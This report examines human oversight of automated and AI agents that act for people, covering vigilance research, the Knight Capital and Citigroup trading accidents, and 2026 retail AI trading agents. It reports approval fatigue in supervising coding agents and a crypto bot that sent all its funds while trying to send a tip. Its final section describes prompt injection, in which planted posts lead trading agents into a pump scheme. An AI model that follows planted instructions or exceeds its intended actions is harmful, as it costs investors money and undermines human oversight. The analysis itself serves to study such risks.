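# AI systems that trade, drive and treat on a person's behalf: the safety and oversight of delegated action

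## Delegating decisions to a machine, and supervising it in name only

A delegated action is a step with real consequences that a machine takes under a person's authority. Trading software sends an order to an exchange, a car steers itself, or a program renews a prescription, and in each case a person is responsible for the result. Aircraft autopilots and automated power plants have worked this way for decades. More recently, people have begun to delegate to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out multi-step tasks by running code, operating other software and sending messages.

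The standard safeguard is to put a human in charge of the machine, and some laws require it. Its protection depends on what the human can see and do. An active supervisor has the information, time, skill and authority to change the machine's decisions, and uses them. A nominal supervisor is formally responsible for the machine's decisions but in practice does not examine or change them. Both may have the same job title and sign the same forms, so the difference may not be visible on an organisation chart.

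### Approving, watching and checking afterwards

A supervisor can review a machine's decision before it takes effect, while it is taking effect, or later. Under prior approval, the machine acts only after a human agrees. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon Web Services builds two versions of this into its Bedrock Agents product. The user can either confirm the proposed action as it stands or take back control to change its parameters and add context.

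A monitor lets the machine act without asking and keeps the power to stop it or take over. A driver assistance system makes the driver a monitor, because it steers and brakes while the driver must watch the road throughout. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task within set conditions and does not need a driver to watch the road.

Retrospective review means checking all or a sample of decisions after they have taken effect. It can expose a recurring fault and prevent the next error, but it helps the person affected by a reviewed decision only if someone can still undo that decision.

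Designers can reduce this work with hard limits and escalation. A hard limit is a bound that the system itself enforces, such as a maximum order size, so it holds whether or not anyone is paying attention. Escalation means that the machine refers cases outside set bounds to a human.

People also change how they supervise a machine as they get used to it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, tracked this among users of its coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a move from approving to monitoring. That seems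 plausible, though interruptions are weak evidence of safety. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), but neither figure measures how many harmful actions they caught.

### What an active supervisor needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) drew on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to ask when a human overseer actually reduces risk. Their overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do and when), self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power amounts to authority. Epistemic access requires both information and the skill to interpret it. Self-control includes staying attentive, which takes time as well as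 will. Fitting intentions are needed because an overseer who can intervene but does not want to is no use.

These needs do not trade off against each other. A supervisor who lacks one of them is nominal however well supplied with the rest.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed the user a command but not what it would do to the files. A one-line instruction to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The user has plenty of authority and may have plenty of time, but the paper concludes that without knowing the command's effects, the user still cannot give informed approval.

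Reviewers cannot keep up when machines act faster than people can read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed, well before any particular failure gets past the reviewer. People also need time to prepare before they take control. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that operators in manually controlled plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over from an automatic system at once has had no such preparation and acts on minimal information.

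Operators lose skills they don't use. An experienced operator can move an industrial process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. According to Bainbridge, an expert who has spent years watching a machine do the work may have become a novice again. Operators also tend to have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

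An overseer can have a stop button and still lack authority over the system. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", which only seem to let the human influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default.

### Why people stop noticing

Research on vigilance began during the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more signals the longer they watched, despite long training and every reason to care. In 1943 the authorities commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, and he recreated the task in a laboratory. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how observers spent two hours watching a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report the occasional double jump. Accuracy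 fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly, according to the US National Academies' chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In many later experiments, at least half of the eventual decline came within the first 15 minutes.

Psychologists define vigilance as the ability to monitor one's surroundings and detect rare but critical events, and they call its decline over a watch the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that Mackworth also looked for remedies, and found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging the observers to be especially attentive had no effect. A written instruction to "remain alert at all times" is therefore a poor safeguard.

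After 75 years, researchers still disagree about what exactly declines. Observers may lose sensitivity, becoming less able to tell a signal from the background. They may also see it as well as before but demand more certainty before reporting it, or they may have looked away or begun to daydream. Two papers in 1963 reached opposite conclusions on the first two possibilities, and Klein and Feltmate report that researchers have recently challenged the evidence for a real loss of sensitivity. The remedy would depend on the answer, since a hesitant supervisor may need a lower threshold for speaking up, while an inattentive one needs a break or an alarm.

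When signals are rarer, observers catch a smaller share of them and respond more slowly. This is the worst finding for anyone who supervises a good machine, because its failures are rare. However, *Vigilance and Target Detection* also covers experiments with complex displays, with between 6 and 36 sources to watch, in which performance hardly declined over several hours, although the observers still missed signals. The decline seen in other laboratory experiments should therefore not be assumed to occur in every cockpit or at every trading desk.

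In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge observes that a designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with the rest, typically watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. She concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." An alarm can do some of the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The owners installed the computer because it decides faster and on more information than the operator can, so the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, using the same human judgement that the owners thought inadequate. Bainbridge also writes that nobody can keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about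 half an hour. That somewhat overstates the vigilance results, since Mackworth's observers got worse but still noticed some signals, though her argument does not depend on it.

"Ironies of Automation" recommends remedies such as a period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is not possible. Bainbridge saw no role for the human in failures that unfold within a few seconds. In her view, those need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the greatest spending on operator training.

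Two further habits have more to do with trust than tiredness. Automation complacency is checking a machine less because it has usually been right. Automation bias is accepting a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews studies that show this bias in clinicians, whose accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Researchers usually treated complacency and bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and explained them together in terms of attention. They found that complacency arises when a person has other tasks competing with the automated one.

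That finding fits AI agents well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users are supposed to supervise an agent while trying to get their own work done. This leads to what the industry calls approval fatigue, in which people keep clicking "approve" without reading.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the individual permission prompts they saw. That alone proves little, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But the company also paid 1,053 professional testers to work through a coding session in which it replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify handing most approvals to an automated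 check, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Still, five in six testers approved the command early in the session, before much fatigue could build up, which suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem. Users rejected far more of the agent's plans, 39%. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and describe what the agent is about to do in terms a person can judge.

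Asking for approval more often can therefore make supervision worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two guards, filters that decide which of an agent's actions a human must approve. One sends its reviewer five actions a day, and the other sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is approving by reflex, and a malicious action late in the queue goes through. The example is hypothetical, but the testers' decline from 17% to 5% is consistent with it.

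A supervisor who has stopped following events also loses situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* shows how situation awareness depends on vigilance, using the example of network security analysts, who must keep attending to a tedious stream of mostly false alerts to understand the threats they face. The loss does no visible harm while the machine works. According to a presentation on NASA's website, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it performs correctly and greater problems when it fails. The presentation proposes systems that show more of their own workings as a way to reduce those problems while keeping the benefits.

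### Who takes the blame

When a supervised machine causes harm, the nominal supervisor is nearby, easy to identify, and tends to be blamed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who bears the moral and legal responsibility for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation.

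Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water to the steam generators. The reactor shut itself down as planned and backup systems started. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Replacement water could not get in because a worker had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed that those valves were in the wrong position. No gauge directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank either, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

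Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission found systemic faults, but it also concluded that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish acknowledges that the operators' actions made things worse, but objects that blame stopped with them. The designers of the control room, and the managers who had put up with weeks of trouble from the clogged pipe, had shaped what the operators could know. Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Two famous accidents and their press coverage can show how blame shifts toward the nearest human, but not how often this happens.

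Sterz and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires causal power, knowledge and self-control, and that these also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On this view, a well-meaning supervisor who lacks the means to be effective is not morally responsible for the outcome, even if the contract says they are.

### How much a reviewer stops

A little arithmetic shows what a human check is worth. Suppose a machine errs in a share *e* of its decisions. A human reviews a share *r* of them, detects an error in a reviewed decision with probability *d*, and stops a detected error in time with probability *a*. The human stops an error only if all three things happen, which has probability *r·d·a*. Harmful decisions therefore get through at the rate

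*e*(1 − *r·d·a*).

In 10,000 decisions with *e* = 2%, *r* = 1, *d* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.9, the machine makes 200 errors. The reviewer looks at every decision, notices 60 of the errors and stops 54, so 146 go through. A company that says "a human reviews every decision" has told us only that *r* = 1. Poor information or lost skill lowers *d*, and too little time or authority lowers *a*. Because the factors multiply, the reviewer stops no errors if either is zero. With the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers, and *a* = 1 because the command waits for an answer, the reviewer would stop about 27 of the 200 errors.

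The formula assumes that the reviewed decisions are a random sample, but good escalation selects the decisions most likely to be wrong. If a machine refers a tenth of its decisions to a human and that tenth contains 80% of the errors, the effective *r* is 0.8.

It also leaves out the harm that reviewers do. People sometimes trust a machine too little and replace a correct decision with a wrong one, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they switched off pumps that the automatic system had rightly started. In the worked example, the machine gets 9,800 decisions right. A reviewer who wrongly replaced 1% of those would add 98 errors, more than the 54 stopped, and the harm would outweigh the benefit at any rate above a little over 0.5%.

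Finally, the detection rate *d* can change. The vigilance experiments found that it falls as errors become rarer, and it probably also falls as *r* rises and the reviewer tires. Suppose engineers halve the machine's error rate to 1% and the reviewer's detection rate also halves, to 0.15. The reviewer then stops 13 or 14 of the 100 errors, and about 86 get through, down from 146. The better machine has still made people safer, but the reviewer now stops fewer than one error in seven, down from more than one in four.

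## Automated orders at Knight Capital (2012) and Citigroup (2022)

Brokers and banks have let software place orders on stock exchanges for decades. A person decides what to buy or sell, and a program divides the order into pieces, times each one and routes it to an exchange. Two accidents with such software, at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, left unusually full public records because regulators investigated them and published their findings. Both systems followed fixed rules that programmers had written, so neither was AI in today's sense. But they traded too fast for anyone to check individual orders, so staff had to rely almost entirely on warnings, most of which they missed or dismissed.

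### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker in New Jersey that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main programs, an order router called SMARS, broke each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges until it had traded the full amount. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out what went wrong. Knight accepted the settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

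The trouble started with Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the router's servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg would keep sending orders without limit if anything switched it on.

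Nothing switched Power Peg on for the next seven years. Then the New York Stock Exchange announced a programme for retail investors' orders, to begin on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the flag would start only the new function. From 27 July its technicians copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages, but one of them missed a server. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

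When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the retail orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag still switched on Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router, which made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. This took 45 minutes, at roughly 1,500 trades a second. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

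Some retail orders for early trading had already reached the router when, at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system began sending 97 automated emails to a group of Knight employees. The emails referred to the router and to an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed such messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to find the fault afterwards. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring these emails could have prevented the accident. That may be optimistic, because Power Peg had been out of use for nine years and an employee who read "disabled" might have assumed that nothing was wrong.

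At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up on Knight's main risk monitor. It was in an account that held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitor did not display limits, so staff had to know them already. The monitor also sent no alerts, lagged when trading was heavy and could not stop the router. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the growing position came from.

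Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so further customer orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too. This was dangerous because the technicians were guessing on a live system, although removing the latest change is a reasonable first guess when a system breaks just after an update. Disconnecting the router before looking for the cause would have been safer, and the SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

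Knight already had automatic shutdowns in one of its trading groups, where some strategies stopped when they passed a profit-and-loss limit. It had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could also send mistaken orders. It paid a $12 million penalty for the 2012 accident, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

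### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading business had several of the automatic limits that Knight's router lacked. Two British regulators investigated Citigroup's accident, and each published a *Final Notice* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises the soundness of banks.

On a bank holiday morning, a Citigroup trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order form had one field for the dollar value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the form created a $444 billion basket, a group of 349 orders to be traded together.

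The trader checked the order's size in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the program used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of the messages were hard blocks, which cancelled an order whatever the trader did. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could override all at once with one click, without reading to the end. A soft block at the bottom of the list should have shown that the whole basket was worth over $100 million, but because of the same missing price data it displayed only that the value "cannot be found". The trader clicked "Override soft warnings".

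A second box then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Poor layout explains the first click better than the second, since the figure in the second box was correct and visible without scrolling. Habit may explain both clicks. After a minor incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader had told the bank that the limit pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months before that, the bank's internal auditors had found that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides in this system were appropriate. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command much as the trader had approved the orders.

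The orders went to an execution algorithm that spreads a sale over the day in proportion to each share's usual trading volume. Selling in small slices limited the damage, but the algorithm still sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, about 24 times the total the trader had intended to sell. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

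The desk that normally monitored the bank's own algorithmic orders was short of staff, with one post vacant for a year. Because of planned leave, it had handed over its work at 8:48 to a desk that normally monitored clients' orders. Within seconds of the orders arriving, the second desk's monitoring system showed 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million and all traceable to a single trader, but nobody passed them on. As prices fell, the desk's staff answered clients' questions about the drop, called other trading desks and read the newswires to find the cause.

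The bank also had a risk team that watched for disorderly trading, but its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the sale had ended, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error by accident after opening a risk screen at 9:07 to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. They expected the screen to show that the bank was $1.075 billion "long", meaning it would gain if prices rose. Instead it showed $800 million "short", and the figure was growing quickly. The trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30, after several attempts.

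Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine also covered four years of weak trading controls, which the PRA had repeatedly raised with the bank.

### Why the limits worked and the warnings did not

In the FCA's figures, the $444 billion basket met these controls in turn:

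| Control | Did a person have to act? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each order ($2 billion or 200 million shares) | No | Cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Pop-up with 711 messages | Yes | Trader overrode the soft blocks |
| Box showing a total of $196 billion | Yes | Trader clicked "OK" |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | No | Rejected 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| Alerts about 284 large orders | Yes | Nobody escalated them |
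| Four automatic controls during trading | Only to release an order | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Risk screen | Yes | Trader cancelled the rest, after $1.4 billion of sales |

Automatic controls stopped or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion, and the warnings stopped none of it. In terms of the residual-error formula, Citigroup's pop-up failed at detection, while Knight's senior staff detected the problem but could not stop it in time. The hard limits did not depend on a person noticing the error or acting in time. They also kept working when the price feed failed, which had undermined both the trader's own check and the warning about the basket's total value.

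The risk screen worked even though it needed human attention, because it showed a single figure that differed from the one the trader had in mind. The pop-up obscured the problem with hundreds of lines about individual orders, none of which showed that the whole sale was thousands of times too large.

Citigroup's hard limits were far from sufficient, though. The limit of $2 billion per order was about 12,000 times the average intended order of about $166,000, so it was too high to catch a typical mistake on this sale. The London desk also had no hard limit on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, and by the time of the accident it was set at $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup added that limit in London eleven days after the accident and cut the limit on single orders to $250 million.

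People also have to maintain hard limits. One of Citigroup's controls suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it again until after the accident. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes a worse lapse in another of the bank's systems. In January 2021 engineers switched off some checks that duplicated others, and a software bug also disabled the control that caught repeated orders. Nobody at the bank knew this control was off until May, when its software sent an exchange more than a million orders for one share, at about 600 a second, and the exchange noticed. Bainbridge raised this problem when she asked who notices that an alarm has stopped working. Staff can at least test a hard limit before it is needed, whereas the trader had to judge the pop-up in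 the middle of a trade.

Limits can also cause errors. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both for exceeding its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff split the purchase and resubmitted part of it, but did not notice until after the closing auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The lone purchase pushed up the price, and the bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The exchange's limit worked as intended, but staff had to fix the orders in a hurry, using a monitoring screen that did not link the two.

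These cases show that a firm should not rely on a pop-up to stop an order it would never want to send. Because regulators publish detailed findings about failures, the cases cannot be used to estimate how often a pop-up makes a trader stop and correct a mistake.

### What the rules leave to human attention

The market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), was already in force when Knight's accident happened. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders of an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that, unless people handle the trade entirely by hand, these checks must be automatic and must come before the order reaches the exchange, so a system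 that sends a bad order and then quickly tries to cancel it does not comply.

The rule lets the broker use its business judgement to decide the size of the limits. The broker may also raise a limit after an order has hit it, if it follows its procedures and records why. The limits cover customers' orders too, but they exist to contain the broker's own exposure, so they are no substitute for the limits that a retail investor might set on an AI trading agent.

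The rule also requires a yearly review and a certificate of compliance from the chief executive. At Knight, both provided supervision in name only. The compliance department listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012 without noticing that, because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error.

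The European rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which the UK kept in its own law after leaving the EU, requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a limit on how many times an algorithm may repeat a strategy before the system switches it off until a designated person turns it back on. Such a limit could have stopped Knight's router within moments. A designated person must also review any material change to a live system before it is made, and that review might have caught the server that had not been updated.

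If a firm wants to send an order that these limits have blocked, its risk managers must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. That is a much stronger form of prior approval than Citigroup's pop-up, which let the trader who had made the mistake dismiss the warnings about it. But the regulation sets no figures for the limits, so a firm can comply by setting a maximum order value that is too high to help.

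The regulation also requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of a firm's outstanding orders immediately. According to guidance from ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, a single decision by the firm should be enough to do this. Someone still has to make that decision, and at Citigroup nobody knew for ten minutes that there were orders to cancel. The trader then opened the risk screen and took about three and a half minutes to cancel them.

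Firms must therefore also monitor their algorithms in real time, through both the trader in charge and an independent risk function. Software must raise an alert within five seconds of the event, but staff need only respond "in a timely manner". At Citigroup, alerts about large orders appeared within seconds, and the people monitoring them did not act on them. To make staff responses more reliable, the regulation requires firms to have enough skilled staff with the authority to challenge traders, but a regulator can measure a five-second delay more easily than it can judge whether a desk has enough people.

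Three years after the Citigroup trade, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined a sample of firms that trade with their own money and still found weaknesses. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, these included unclear responsibility for trading controls, uneven technical knowledge among compliance staff and under-resourced surveillance.

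## AI agents that trade for retail investors

At Knight and Citigroup, professionals supervised software that followed fixed rules. In 2026 several brokers began letting ordinary customers hand their trading to AI agents, which work out what an instruction requires. The customer supervises the agent, usually without training or a monitoring desk and while doing other things.

The American broker Public introduced agentic trading on 31 March, followed by Robinhood on 27 May, the crypto exchange Coinbase on 11 June and SoFi in late June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). The German broker Scalable Capital has since opened its platform to the major AI assistants, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026).

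Robinhood's first version suited technically minded customers who already had an agent to connect. On 29 September the company announced Robinhood Agents, which run inside its app and need no technical setup. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week. Robinhood (2026) said only that the agents would be available "soon" to eligible customers in the US.

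### From a sentence to an order

A customer opens a separate account for the agent, puts money in it and picks a language model. In the demonstration Roberts watched, the options were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The customer then types an instruction in plain English.

An instruction such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock" leaves the model almost nothing to decide. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page for customers who connect outside agents, gives a much less specific example, in which the agent reads news and industry reports and builds a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". Here the model chooses the companies and how much of each to buy. Robo-advisers, an older kind of automated investing service, allow far less discretion. They ask the customer a few questions, assign a ready-made mix of funds and rebalance it from time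 to time.

A language model only produces text, so it needs tools, small programs that it can call by name, to reach the brokerage. Outside agents connect to Robinhood's tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to other services. An early list in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* has ten tools. Seven only look up information such as prices, balances and past orders. Of the other three, one simulates an order and returns any warnings, one places an order, and one cancels an open order. To buy the Ford shares, a model might look up the ticker symbol, fetch the price, check that the account has enough money, simulate the order and then place it, with or without asking the customer first.

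The customer can also leave a standing instruction, which Robinhood calls a Loop. In September, Robinhood described Loops as coming soon. A Loop might check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold, or run a strategy overnight. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* for employees who tested the product before its release, testers could schedule an automation to run as often as every minute, and it could place several trades each time. The terms for customers may differ.

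Small ambiguities in an instruction can be expensive when an agent runs unattended. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a made-up company's shares "every time the price decreases 2% or more in 1 day". Suppose an automation checks the price every minute and buys whenever it is down at least 2% for the day. If the price falls 2% at the opening and stays there, the agent will buy 390 times in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day and spend $39,000, when the customer probably meant to spend $100. A good model would be unlikely to interpret the instruction that way, and the agent would stop when the account ran out of money. But Knight's router made much the same mistake when it kept filling orders that were already complete. The testers' agreement makes the user responsible for checking an automation's logic.

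### What the safeguards cover

The separate account is the strongest protection. An outside agent can read the details of all the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade in only one, so a customer who deposits $1,000 and lets the agent buy shares with it can lose at most $1,000, even without ever looking at the app. Losses can exceed the deposit if the agent trades with borrowed money, which the testers' agreement allowed for, or uses certain options strategies.

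Roberts reports that customers can also limit how much the agent trades at a time. This is a hard limit, but the customer has to choose a sensible figure. Even Citigroup's specialists set one far too high, and a beginner has less knowledge to base the choice on.

The third safeguard is requiring the customer's approval before a trade. For agents created in the app, this setting is on by default, and customers see it during setup. The arrangement for outside agents was looser. When the service launched in May, Robinhood (2026) promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", and its help page warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. That suggests the check depended on the agent following its instructions. If the broker's own system holds the order until the customer agrees, the check works even when the agent doesn't follow them. A guide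 by Finder, written after Robinhood had added the in-app agents, described trade approvals as "still rolling out" for part of the service.

Customers have a reason to switch approvals off for agents that run in a loop. If an agent trades overnight, the price may move before the customer wakes up and approves the trade. But leaving approvals on may not help much, judging by Anthropic's experiment with professional testers.

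Customers can also stop the agent. Robinhood told reporters that customers could disable it instantly, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026). Under the testers' agreement, however, switching the agent off prevented new orders but did not cancel those Robinhood had already received. It was therefore weaker than the "kill functionality" that European rules require of trading firms.

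Rival services divide the work between software and customer in different ways. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared their published terms:

| Service | Protection built into the service | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agents | Separate account | Read a notification of each trade and disconnect the agent if necessary |
| Public | Agent acts only within one brokerage environment | Approve each agent before it starts |
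| SoFi's Composer | Trades follow rules set in advance | Set the rules, and test them on past prices if desired |
| Coinbase for Agents | Separate sub-account, with caps on capital and trade size | Choose the caps and the permitted assets |
| Coinbase Advisor | No action without approval | Approve every action |

### How much there is to approve

By late September more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents. Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, which is about 200 times per account. If each transaction were a trade that the customer had to approve, and each approval took ten seconds, the average customer would spend about 33 minutes a day approving trades.

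Robinhood describes the figure differently in its own announcement, saying that agents "use Robinhood's tools" almost 30 million times a day. Looking up a price is one use of a tool, so an automation that checks one price every minute would use tools 390 times in a trading day without buying anything.

The company did not break the total down, so the number of orders could be quite small. If one use in twenty were an order, the average account would place ten orders a day, and approving them at ten seconds each would take less than two minutes. But a customer who spent five minutes judging each order, by looking into the company and the reason for buying it, would need 50 minutes a day. Few people would bother with an agent that made so much work for them. Usage is also uneven, and customers with the busiest agents have the most to check.

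### A small tip that became $250,000

In February 2026 an OpenAI employee built a crypto-trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, gave it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". Within three days of going live, the bot tried to send a small tip to a stranger on the social network X and instead sent everything it held. Finder, citing the bot, reports that the holdings were worth about $250,000.

Finder attributes the loss to an autonomous system misreading a plain-language instruction. Confusing the units or using a wrong figure for the bot's balance could have produced the same result. A $100 cap on each transfer would have stopped the payment in any of these cases, but the bot evidently had no cap below its total holdings. Prior approval might also have stopped the payment, if the person approving it had looked at the amount. The instruction to make no mistakes could not replace a cap or prior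 approval, because it gave the software nothing to check the payment against.

Lobstar Wilde was a days-old experimental bot with no brokerage account. Its accident could not have happened through the ten tools on Robinhood's early list, because none of them sends money to anyone else. Leaving out a dangerous tool is a very dependable hard limit. An agent with those ten tools can still buy the wrong shares, or too many of them, and Lobstar Wilde's single accident doesn't show how often that happens.

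### Planted text and crowded trades

A trading agent can be misled by what it reads. Robinhood's help page suggests asking an agent for the arguments for and against a share based on "news, social sentiment, and recent quotes", but anyone can write a social media post. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or message, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from its user.

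A fraudster could use either method to run an old scheme. They would buy a thinly traded share, plant text that leads agents to buy it too, and sell once the agents' orders had pushed up the price. Criminals already do something similar with stolen passwords, which they would not need if they used planted text. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes a notable rise in account takeovers, some of which thieves use to drive up the prices of small companies' shares.

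The separate account would limit each customer's loss, but an approval prompt might not prevent that loss. If the prompt shows only the share's name, the price and the amount, the customer can't see that the agent is buying because of a fabricated post. Coding agents' approval prompts can have the same weakness.

Agents could also disturb the market without any fraud, by making similar trades at the same time. In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, warned that agents trained on similar data, or responding similarly to market signals, might herd and so increase volatility. The design of Robinhood's in-app agents gives some reason for concern. Customers choose from a short list of models, one of them free until the end of 2026, and the agents start with the same market data. One of the optional data services looks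 for shares that are going viral on social media. But customers give their agents different instructions, which should make the agents trade less alike.

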